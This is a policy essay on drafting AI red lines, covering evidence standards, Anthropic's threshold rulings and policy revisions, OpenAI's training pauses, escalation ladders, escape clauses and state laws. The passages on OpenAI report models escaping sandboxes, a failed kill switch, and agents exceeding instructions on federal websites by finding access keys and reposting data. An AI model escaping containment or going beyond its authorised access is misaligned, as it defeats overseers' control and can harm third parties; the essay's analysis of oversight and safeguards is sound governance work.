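Governments have had the same argument about AI laws. In September 2024, during the dispute over a California bill to regulate the most capable models, 17 researchers proposed a compromise in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that any "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence of risk that meets a high standard. They wanted studies of marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also called for more transparency and for early warnings before models cross predefined red lines.

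Their last proposal was a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely the conditions are could still work on it together. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. It also suggested a test of sincerity: people committed to evidence-based regulation should offer concrete triggers for action, and those who refuse may only want to prevent regulation. A drafter can use the same test on a sceptic who says the evidence isn't good enough yet, by asking them to write down what evidence would be enough.

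Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence favours delay. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and a clean record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The paper also cites common legal advice that companies avoid writing down dangers they notice, because a court might later see the documents. If a company given this advice only has to act once danger is proven, the people best placed to find the proof have a reason not to record it.

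Casper and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which kept asking for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Such demands can be insincere, but a sceptic who names a trigger and agrees to pay for the test is making a different kind of demand.

For a red line, the most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for instance by making them register models, report incidents or commission outside risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. Poor evidence is also a reason to adopt process rules sooner,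 because they produce evidence and usually burden developers much less.

The two groups therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard of evidence for highly committal policy, and by July 2025 the same group was recommending that governments make developers disclose more about their safety practices. Both positions fit a rule that requires more evidence for more burdensome responses, so a slight suspicion is enough to require another test but not to stop a release. Neither group resolves the hardest case, in which the disputed mitigation is a pause and the tests remain unclear. Casper and colleagues do not say that the pause should go ahead, and Bommasani and colleagues do not say how much evidence would justify it.

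### Sixteen employees and one threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped rule out that it had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 based the decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether three months of work on tools and other support would be more than 50 percent likely to make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher.

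Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then went back to the five who had said yes. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with that, such as doubts that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. According to the company, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported a final result of none out of 16.

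Critics objected that Anthropic had questioned only the five people who said yes, the answer that went against its interests. If those five misunderstood the threshold, some of the other eleven may have too, but following up with just the five could only lower the number of yeses. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the models' heaviest users, while this one deliberately included other staff, who may have known less about what the model could do.

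The ruling may still have been right. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model under its existing safeguards, but thought the process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next model. Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised for models of this strength. A finding that the model had crossed the threshold would have required a similar written case, so Anthropic took much of the same precaution without making that finding.

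At about the same time, other critics argued online that companies had already passed their red lines without acknowledging it. They said that each time a capability arrived, it led only to an argument about definitions. This is overstated for biology in 2025, because Anthropic openly said that it could not rule out the capability and switched on the safeguards. The trial with 153 novices also provides little evidence that the models of that summer had clearly crossed the line.

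The criticism applies more strongly to AI research. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 ruling, Anthropic published a new policy with a different measure, the overall pace of AI progress. It had been working on the policy for about a year, so the difficult ruling can't have been the original reason for the change. But outsiders never learned whether or when a model met the old threshold.

If parties must rely on a survey, they can remove some of these problems by agreeing in advance on who will take part and how many yeses will trigger the mitigation. An outsider should then follow up on either every answer or none. Staff will still have an interest in the result, particularly when a yes would bring a burdensome mitigation.

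### Drafting for an unclear result

The simplest remedy is a safety margin, like the buffer Karnofsky proposed. In the trial with 100 people in each group, the trigger could be a success ratio of 1.5 instead of 2. If 6 percent succeed unaided, the trial would miss a model that doubles the success rate about 25 percent of the time instead of 45 percent, but false alarms would rise from about 15 percent to 27 percent. A sceptic is more likely to accept the extra false alarms if they lead to further tests or a light safeguard.

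The margin should be in units that testers can measure. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it tested and the point of danger. A year later the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. A margin in test scores is cruder, but both sides can check it.

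METR has already drafted a version of the two-stage testing described earlier. Its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers who are behind the leaders, has each developer set maximum scores on inexpensive public benchmarks for general ability and for skills related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. These maximums are meant to be well below the scores of human experts and the leading models of early 2024. If a model reaches any of them, the developer must tell its chief executive and an outside auditor, and start a much more thorough evaluation. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, used a programming benchmark in a similar way.

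METR's thorough evaluation puts the burden of proof on the developer. Testers look for tasks that any model with the dangerous capability could do, then try to show that the model being tested cannot do them, even with fine-tuning and the best available tools. If they cannot rule out the capability with a safety margin, the developer must put the mitigation in place or halt. The developer must repeat the process at least every six months, and sooner for a model trained with at least four times the effective computing power used for the last one it evaluated.

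The cheap benchmarks save small developers from paying for tests they don't need. They help the leading companies much less, because those companies' models would exceed almost any cheap benchmark on the first day. For them, the agreement needs an outcome between a clear pass and a clear fail on the hard test.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the bottlenecks in making a weapon. The novice trial suggests how this might work, because an effect showed up in the number of steps people completed but not in the number of projects they finished. A sceptic can fairly object that people who get further through a project may still not finish it. Progress on the steps would therefore be a better trigger for an interim safeguard than for the full mitigation.

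An interim safeguard also needs an end date. For the trial of a model that might double novices' success, the clause could read:

> If the trial neither establishes nor rules out a doubling, the developer must apply the interim safeguards in the annex for 180 days. The safeguards then lapse unless the panel finds that a doubling is more likely than not. Days on which the developer withholds access from the testers do not count towards the 180.

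For the first 180 days, doubt is enough to keep the safeguards in place. After that, someone has to make a positive case for keeping them, though it need not be conclusive. This protects the sceptic from a temporary measure that never ends and gives the concerned party six months to gather better evidence. The sentence about access prevents the developer from stalling until the 180 days are over.

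The clause also needs a provision for new models, because companies release them more often than every 180 days. If each release restarted the period, the safeguards would never lapse. The parties could count the time elapsed under the previous model toward the new model's period, unless the new model scores significantly higher on tests named in advance.

### Who should rule

In METR's template, the evaluation report goes to a company committee and an outside organisation, which make the final determination about what the model cannot do. An agreement between parties who distrust each other should also specify what happens if these two disagree, because otherwise the developer can release the model while they argue.

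Anthropic has moved some way towards outside review. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports. The trust also approves the reviewers. In February 2026, Karnofsky explained why the company was reluctant to commit to such reviews earlier. A reviewer sees sensitive information and gains the credibility to criticise the company in public, and the company cannot easily reply to criticism it thinks unfair without revealing secrets.

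Suitable reviewers are also hard to find. Many of Anthropic's employees know people in AI safety organisations socially, and may become major donors to the nonprofits that could do the reviews. Karnofsky doubted that government agencies would want to give public opinions on individual companies. Academics can have conflicts of interest too. Casper and colleagues pointed out that five of the 17 researchers behind the evidence-based proposal had industry ties that the proposal did not list.

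A completely neutral panel may be impossible, but the parties can balance known interests. Each could appoint one member of a three-person panel, with a chair whom both accept. If the two appointed members usually support the side that chose them, the chair will decide most disputes, so the parties should agree on the chair before they sign the agreement. All three panel members should disclose their funding and investments.

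The panel should answer a narrow question, such as whether a doubling is more likely than not. If it has to decide whether a model is "too dangerous", its members will bring in their own views about the number of attackers and how much risk is tolerable. The panel also needs access to the same evidence as the company. MCNAIR had only public evidence about Mythos 5.1, and METR had to leave out much of the most informative evidence when it published its assessment of Anthropic's pace. A panel could examine such evidence in confidence and publish its ruling with as much of its reasoning as confidentiality allows.

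Finally, the agreement has to specify what happens if the panel reaches no decision. If the safeguards lapse when the panel is late, the developer's appointee has a reason to delay, and if they continue, the concerned party's appointee has a reason to delay. One solution is to let the chair rule alone after the deadline.

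## Setting a mitigation both sides can afford

Ruling that a model has crossed a red line achieves nothing if the developer can't or won't take the required action. Anthropic's policy is the best-documented example. In 2023 the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. By early 2026 it thought keeping this promise might mean pausing for years, and it dropped the promise.

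### How requirements became recommendations

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next set of safeguards in place before a model needed them.

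Anthropic had some flexibility at the lower levels. In a later version of the old policy, it promised that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it first applied these safeguards. It amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state, and described this as a minor revision.

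The higher levels were the problem. Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4, but people generally took it to include protecting a model's weights from state-backed thieves. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, turned this security into a recommendation for the whole industry. The table compares the old policy with version 3.4, now in force.

| Capability | Old policy, by 2025 | Company's own plan now | Recommendation for the industry |
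|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams gain little ability to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with novel weapons | ASL-4, widely taken to include security against states | Safeguards as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that most states could not defeat |
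| Dramatic acceleration of AI research | ASL-4 or above | Ambitious security research, close logging of AI development, alignment tests and reviewed risk reports | Security against top-tier states, and protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic also added two kinds of document. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out dated goals, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", not hard commitments.

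Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. Some revisions tightened it, such as April's, which gave the company's trust a say over outside reviewers. The July revision loosened a rule on internal scrutiny. Anthropic had promised to show the unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, but now it must show them to only 200 employees.

### Karnofsky's reasons

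Karnofsky's case for the change starts with a success. ASL-3 required Anthropic to make it very difficult to get weapons advice through jailbreaks, which get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to run them cheaply, and other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate work the filters blocked. Karnofsky thinks so many teams would not have cooperated without a public goal that the leadership supported. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

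The security half of ASL-3 went less well. Some staff thought the aim was to stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the model weights, while others had a much easier goal in mind. Karnofsky worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from routine security work that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

For the levels above ASL-3, Karnofsky saw no achievable target. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the upper thresholds within two years. He could not see how to secure the weights against states in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or offering the models to very few customers. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement didn't take effect soon. Karnofsky compares this to running a race, where someone aiming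 for a personal best will probably finish faster than someone aiming for the world record.

The unachievable target then affected how the company read its tests. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed an upper threshold, its policy would require a ruinous pause. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the capability, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable rulings, but he did not want to rely on it to resist that pressure.

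Finally, Karnofsky thought that pausing alone would do little good. Some rivals would see it as an opportunity. Because of the grey zone, Anthropic would have to pause long before it could convince others of the danger, so it might seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepted that a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but didn't think anyone could describe those circumstances well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

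The argument that pausing alone is futile is stronger for misuse than for accidents. A terrorist who can't get help from Anthropic's model can turn to a rival's, so if Anthropic has a three-month lead and pauses for a year, it delays access by at most three months. With accidents, each developer adds its own risk. If two developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is 19 percent. If one stops and the other carries on as before, the chance falls to 10 percent. With five such developers, one stopping lowers it only from about 41 to 34 percent. These figures leave out Karnofsky's point that the pause might encourage the others to go faster.

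### The case that Anthropic broke its word

Critics argued that Anthropic had dropped its commitments just as they were about to constrain it. They accepted that doing so openly was better than quietly breaking a promise on the day of a release. But people had relied on the promise, and the critics thought companies and governments would now find it harder to trust such commitments.

They also rejected the defence that the policy had always included an escape clause. As Williams and Freund describe it, the 2023 clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The critics argued that under either version someone else had to behave dangerously first.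 Under version 3.0, Anthropic could be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it had once thought necessary.

Anthropic had blamed some of its difficulties on thresholds that turned out to be ambiguous. The critics replied that Anthropic had written those thresholds itself, and that it had not tried making a sacrifice large enough to get governments' attention. A defender asked who had proposed clearer thresholds that would have worked. The critics thought finding them was the company's job, which is fair, but whoever drafts a red line still has to find clear thresholds that work.

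Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they valued the new reports. But they feared that other companies would weaken their policies without publishing similar reports. They pointed out that Anthropic would still largely be "grading its own homework", and suggested binding promises it could keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

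Karnofsky is persuasive about the design. Anthropic had worked out which safeguards would make the risk low without checking whether it could build them in time, and it had no intermediate standard between ASL-3 and a target that seemed out of reach. On incentives, the critics are more persuasive, because the company that bore the burden also ran and interpreted the tests and could amend the policy. Better-chosen safeguards would have reduced the temptation to use those powers, but the company would still have had them.

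### How an expensive mitigation distorts a ruling

The size of a mitigation affects even an honest developer. In the earlier arithmetic, mitigating is worthwhile only if the probability of the capability exceeds *c*/*h*, the cost divided by the value of the harm prevented. The sceptic put *h* at 30.

Suppose this sceptic is a developer with four models and thinks their chances of having the capability are 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The last column shows how much of the total expected harm each mitigation would prevent if the developer used it only on the models where it seemed worthwhile.

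| Mitigation | Cost | Harm it prevents | Worthwhile above | Models covered | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 10 | All | 33% | 3 of 4 | 90% |
| A long pause | 22 | All | 73% | 1 of 4 | 40% |
| An interim safeguard | 1 | Half | 7% | 4 of 4 | 50% |

The long pause works perfectly whenever it happens, but it prevents less harm overall than a safeguard that is half as effective. If the pause cost more than 30, this developer would not think it worthwhile even for a model that certainly had the capability. Such a developer is unlikely to announce that it has crossed the line and that it will ignore the consequences. It will find it easier to conclude that the tests don't show a crossing.

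An independent panel would help, because its members don't pay for the pause. But the developer still has to comply with a ruling that it will consider an expensive mistake.

### A threshold Anthropic did declare

Karnofsky's claim that less burdensome consequences lead to more honest rulings had a rough test in November 2026. Anthropic's threshold for AI research now applies if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that AI has plausibly helped to cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told them it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

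A finding like this could have led to a very long pause under the old policy. The new policy called for the measures in the table's third column, some of which Anthropic had already begun. It had launched its ambitious security projects by April. It had also promised to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met a version of this goal, limited to weapons filters, on 6 October, almost three months early.

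This fits Karnofsky's theory, but there are other explanations. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, but not for misreading a voluntary policy. Outsiders had also begun to say that Anthropic might have crossed the line. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by mid-July. The next day, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's evidence that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

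Some doubts about the rulings remained even after the consequences became less burdensome. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the line by July, so the August ruling may have been correct. But METR thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration.

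The side worried about the risk gains less from an early, honest declaration if the declaration changes little. When Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic did take a more costly step on 30 November, when its chief executive announced the pause in general releases. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed training. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers must slow down enough to proceed safely. He presents the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral.

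### OpenAI's pauses of July and September

By then OpenAI had paused training twice, first in July after the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources into safety. The same day, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the pause covered only some of the company's training.

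The second began in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer in which its AI agents went beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. In one case they found keys that developers use to get data from the Department of Education, but collected only public information. In another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

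These incidents may not have been the main reason for the pause. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to a separate event on 20 September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment and the kill switch failed.

Both pauses followed incidents, and there is no public evidence that a written threshold required either. On 1 September, between the two pauses, OpenAI announced that Astra had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That finding may have made the company more cautious, but the accounts of both pauses cite what models had done, not a test result.

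OpenAI does not appear to have published the exact length of either pause. If the first began in July and was still in force on 18 August, it lasted at least two and a half weeks. It can't have lasted more than about twelve weeks, because OpenAI was training again by the time the second began. OpenAI set no end date for the second pause, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also expected to have to pause again.

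OpenAI does not appear to have said how much the pauses delayed its training. The nearest figure is the computing overhead of about 20 percent for its new monitoring, but that overhead is continuing and doesn't measure the training time lost to the pauses. Other developers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI gave up a few days' progress or a large part of its lead.

Karnofsky predicted in February that no leading company would pause or slow down significantly because of this sort of policy. He may still be right, since neither company is known to have paused because a written rule required it. But the pauses show that leading developers can stop for a while, particularly after an incident that everyone can see. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic had earlier held back Mythos for four months.

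A sceptic could conclude that, even without a red line, developers will pause when they need to. The concerned party will notice that both of OpenAI's pauses came after a model had escaped or misbehaved, and that OpenAI alone decided when each would end.

### Responses in steps

A developer is more likely to accept a serious mitigation if smaller ones come first and each is temporary. The escalating steps below use the tests and panel described earlier.

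| What has happened | What the developer must do | When the requirement ends |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap test reaches its limit | Run the hard test | When the result is in |
| The hard test is unclear | Apply the interim safeguards | After 180 days, unless the panel finds the capability more likely than not |
| The panel finds the capability more likely than not | Put the full safeguards in place before any wider release | When new evidence persuades the panel otherwise |
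| The full safeguards fail, or a model escapes its controls | Stop training more capable models for 60 days | After 60 days, unless the panel renews the pause |

The developer can budget for the block in the last row. If a month's delay costs $500 million, as in the earlier example, the first 60 days would cost about $1 billion, while an open-ended pause that lasted two years would cost $12 billion. OpenAI has already stopped training twice without a rule requiring it, so a block of this length may not be far beyond what a leading developer will accept.

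The drafter also has to specify which activity must stop when the red line is crossed. Pausing general release protects the public from misuse, but doesn't by itself prevent the company from using the model internally to build a stronger one. A pause in training is more relevant to a red line on AI research.

The concerned party gives up full protection at the first sign of danger. They also accept that the lower steps make the top one harder to justify. In the earlier table, the sceptic thought a long pause was worthwhile for a model with an 80 percent chance of having the capability. Once an interim safeguard is preventing half the harm, moving to the pause costs 21 more and prevents only another 15 by the sceptic's estimate, so the sceptic would oppose it even if the model certainly had the capability. The concerned party, who values the harm at 100, would want the pause at any probability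 above 42 percent. Because the two sides will disagree most at the top step, the ladder most needs a panel there.

Renewals have a similar drawback. The concerned party has to win the argument again every 60 days, against a developer whose losses are growing.

### Safeguards that are useful anyway

Some mitigations are useful even if the dangerous capability never appears. Better security also protects a company's trade secrets. Close monitoring of AI agents helps catch ordinary mistakes, such as posting a government agency's information where it doesn't belong. Anthropic's plan to log all critical AI development would also help it detect a dishonest employee.

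These side benefits reduce the net cost of a false alarm. In the earlier example, the sceptic could tolerate false alarms for about 8.9 percent of harmless models. If the mitigation still cost 10 but brought side benefits worth 6, the sceptic could tolerate about 29 percent. The parties could then use a much cheaper test.

If a mitigation's benefits, apart from reducing the disputed risk, are worth more than its cost, the developer should adopt it now, without waiting for a trigger. A red line is most useful for mitigations that have some of these other benefits, but not enough for the sceptic to accept the cost now.

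If the parties choose only mitigations that both find useful, the concerned party gives up some choice over what the developer works on and may lose the mitigations that matter most to it. The safeguards that suit a business are not always the ones that do most to prevent a catastrophe. For example, a company has its own reasons to keep criminals out of its customer records, but fewer to spend heavily on stopping a state from stealing a model it is about to replace.

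### Sharing the cost

The developer usually pays for the whole mitigation, while much of the benefit goes to other people. In the earlier example, a perfect trigger was worth 54 to the concerned party and 1 to the sceptic. The concerned party could pay part of the sceptic's costs and still be far better off than with no agreement.

A contribution towards the cost could win over the sceptic who values a mitigation at 8 when it costs 10. No test can make that deal worthwhile, but a contribution of 3 would. It could come from a government or a foundation, and need not be cash. Public agencies could help defend weights against foreign states, which a company can hardly do alone, and a fund could pay for larger, faster laboratory trials. Several developers could also share the cost of a trial, since they would all need similar control groups.

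The developer should be paid only after the trigger fires, and only if it complies. If it were paid at signing, it would already have the money when the trigger fired and would still face the full cost of complying.

The concerned party gives up the principle that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. It may also pay for work the developer would have done anyway, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate what that work costs. A foundation that pays for a safeguard may find it awkward to criticise the company that runs it.

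### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's old and new policies both depend on what rivals do. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic's old policy started with demanding safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. Its new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The starting point matters because each developer is watching the others. If all of them promise strong safeguards unless a rival falls short, the safeguards stay strong until one company defects, and then the others may weaken theirs too. If they instead promise to strengthen their safeguards once the others have, no developer has to go first, and the safeguards may never get stronger.

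Anthropic has tried to address the futility argument with a commitment for when it is ahead. A pause does the most good while nobody else can offer the same capability. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model over the AI research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

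But for the concerned party, the wording puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because it requires clear evidence that the leader's rivals are behind. A leader will rarely have that evidence, since companies keep their best models secret. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether one of these commitments applies. A stronger version would presume that the leader has time to pause unless the panel finds that a rival is close. Several developers could give the panel confidential test results, so that it could judge how close the rivals are without revealing one company's secrets to another.

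Anthropic's second, more modest promise is to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can do so at similar cost. This could spread good practice without requiring anyone to pause, but it doesn't address safeguards that no company has adopted.

If the concerned party accepts any condition about rivals, they give up protection in the case they may fear most, a close race in which one reckless company refuses to sign. They may still prefer a conditional promise to an unconditional one that the developer will abandon under the same pressure.

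### Escape clauses

An escape clause should be hard enough to use that the promise still constrains the developer, but not so hard that the developer would rather abandon the agreement. Anthropic's first escape clause was narrow. The company broadened it a year later and eventually replaced the whole policy without having needed to use the clause.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy and waiting until Anthropic had to invoke the clause. He rejected this partly because staff would have had to work from two conflicting plans. He also thought that invoking the clause in the grey zone would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient. The critics could answer that rewriting the policy taught those companies the same thing.

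The current policy has a procedure that serves some of the same purpose. If Anthropic concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly because its rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must explain how it compares with them and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the company's trust must both approve the report. This makes the decision visible, but everyone who approves it is part of Anthropic's own governance.

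An agreement between two parties could use something stricter:

> A developer may suspend a safeguard only if the panel finds that a rival has released a model with the same capability and without an equivalent safeguard, or will do so within 60 days. The developer must publish the finding. The suspension ends after 90 days unless the panel renews it. The developer must continue all testing and keep its weights secure during the suspension.

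The sceptic avoids losing the market to a company that never signed. The concerned party keeps the tests and the security of the weights, and gets a public statement that the race has made development less safe. But it gives up the safeguard itself while a dangerous capability is spreading. It also has to accept that a rival's behaviour can release the developer from its promise, however careful the panel is.

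Those conditions have little effect if the developer can avoid them by amending the agreement. Anthropic's board can change its policy after consulting the trust, and the company does not have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. In an agreement between two parties, both should have to consent to any change that weakens a safeguard, and the change should not apply to a model that the developer has already begun to test.

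## Getting a line adopted and keeping it in force

Companies and governments have adopted many documents about dangerous AI capabilities but very few complete red lines. Nearly all of these documents let each developer choose its own threshold, and most let it choose its own response too.

### Twenty signatures and twelve policies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety policies, and METR records that four more have since joined. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the main promises. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless mitigated, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

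On paper, this is as demanding as a concerned party could ask for. But each company sets its own thresholds, and they apply to risk, so a company that thinks its models are nearly harmless could sign without expecting to give anything up.

Twelve of the twenty had published a policy by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues count all eight as having broken their promise.

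None of the three Chinese signatories has published a policy, but Chinese developers have made other commitments. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to assess their models' safety before release. The following July, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model policy for developers to adopt. Under this policy, crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning that more protection is needed, while crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on development or release.

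### How the policies score

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve policies against practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups. It scores each policy from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with lower scores for phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers scored the policies first, and two more checked the scores.

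Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing clause for each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best clauses combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
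| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% | 39% |

The last row matters most for a red line because it covers the thresholds and the safeguards paired with them. Even the best clauses from existing policies, combined, score only 39 percent there, so a drafter can't assemble a good red line from them. Companies do better at describing who decides whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for their decision procedures.

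Looking for risks that nobody has yet listed was among the weakest items, with nine companies scoring zero and the rest no more than 10 percent. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

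Stelling and colleagues' scores are more useful for finding missing clauses than for judging which company is safest. They acknowledge that they scored what companies wrote, not what the companies did or how well they chose their thresholds. A sceptic could also object that scoring AI companies against the nuclear industry assumes the danger is comparable, though Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. The rankings also depend heavily on the method. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but far behind it in another group's assessment that looked beyond the written policies. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that came first.

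### What lawmakers accepted

Three American states and the European Union have since built on these policies. The newest law, in Illinois, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

| Measure | Start | What developers must do | Check or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
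| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report the most urgent incidents within 24 hours | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties to the other two states | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
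| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Give regulators a framework with tiers of risk; report serious incidents within days | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance with the binding AI Act |

None of the four specifies a level of capability and the response it requires. California's law lists the dangers a framework must cover, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control. The developer sets its own thresholds and decides what it will do when a model crosses them. New York's law works in much the same way.

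The EU code comes closest to a red line, although developers still define their own tiers. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a developer must base its tiers on measurable capabilities and include at least one that no current model has reached. The developer must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier, which gives regulators time to prepare.

These laws require companies to publish their policies, and a company can now be fined for breaking its own. The concerned party gains a promise with some legal force, and the sceptic avoids a threshold chosen by the state. But the fines also give companies a reason to write vaguer policies, because it is hard to violate a policy that says the company "may consider" pausing rather than that it will. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation in California.

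### Why the demanding triggers are missing

Critics of if-then commitments say that lawmakers have shown no interest in them and that campaigners should have pushed for legal liability or limits on data centres instead. Defenders reply that the EU code and California's law include much of the approach, while proposals for an immediate pause have made no progress. Both are partly right, because lawmakers have accepted testing, disclosure and written thresholds but have not required developers to stop at a specified capability.

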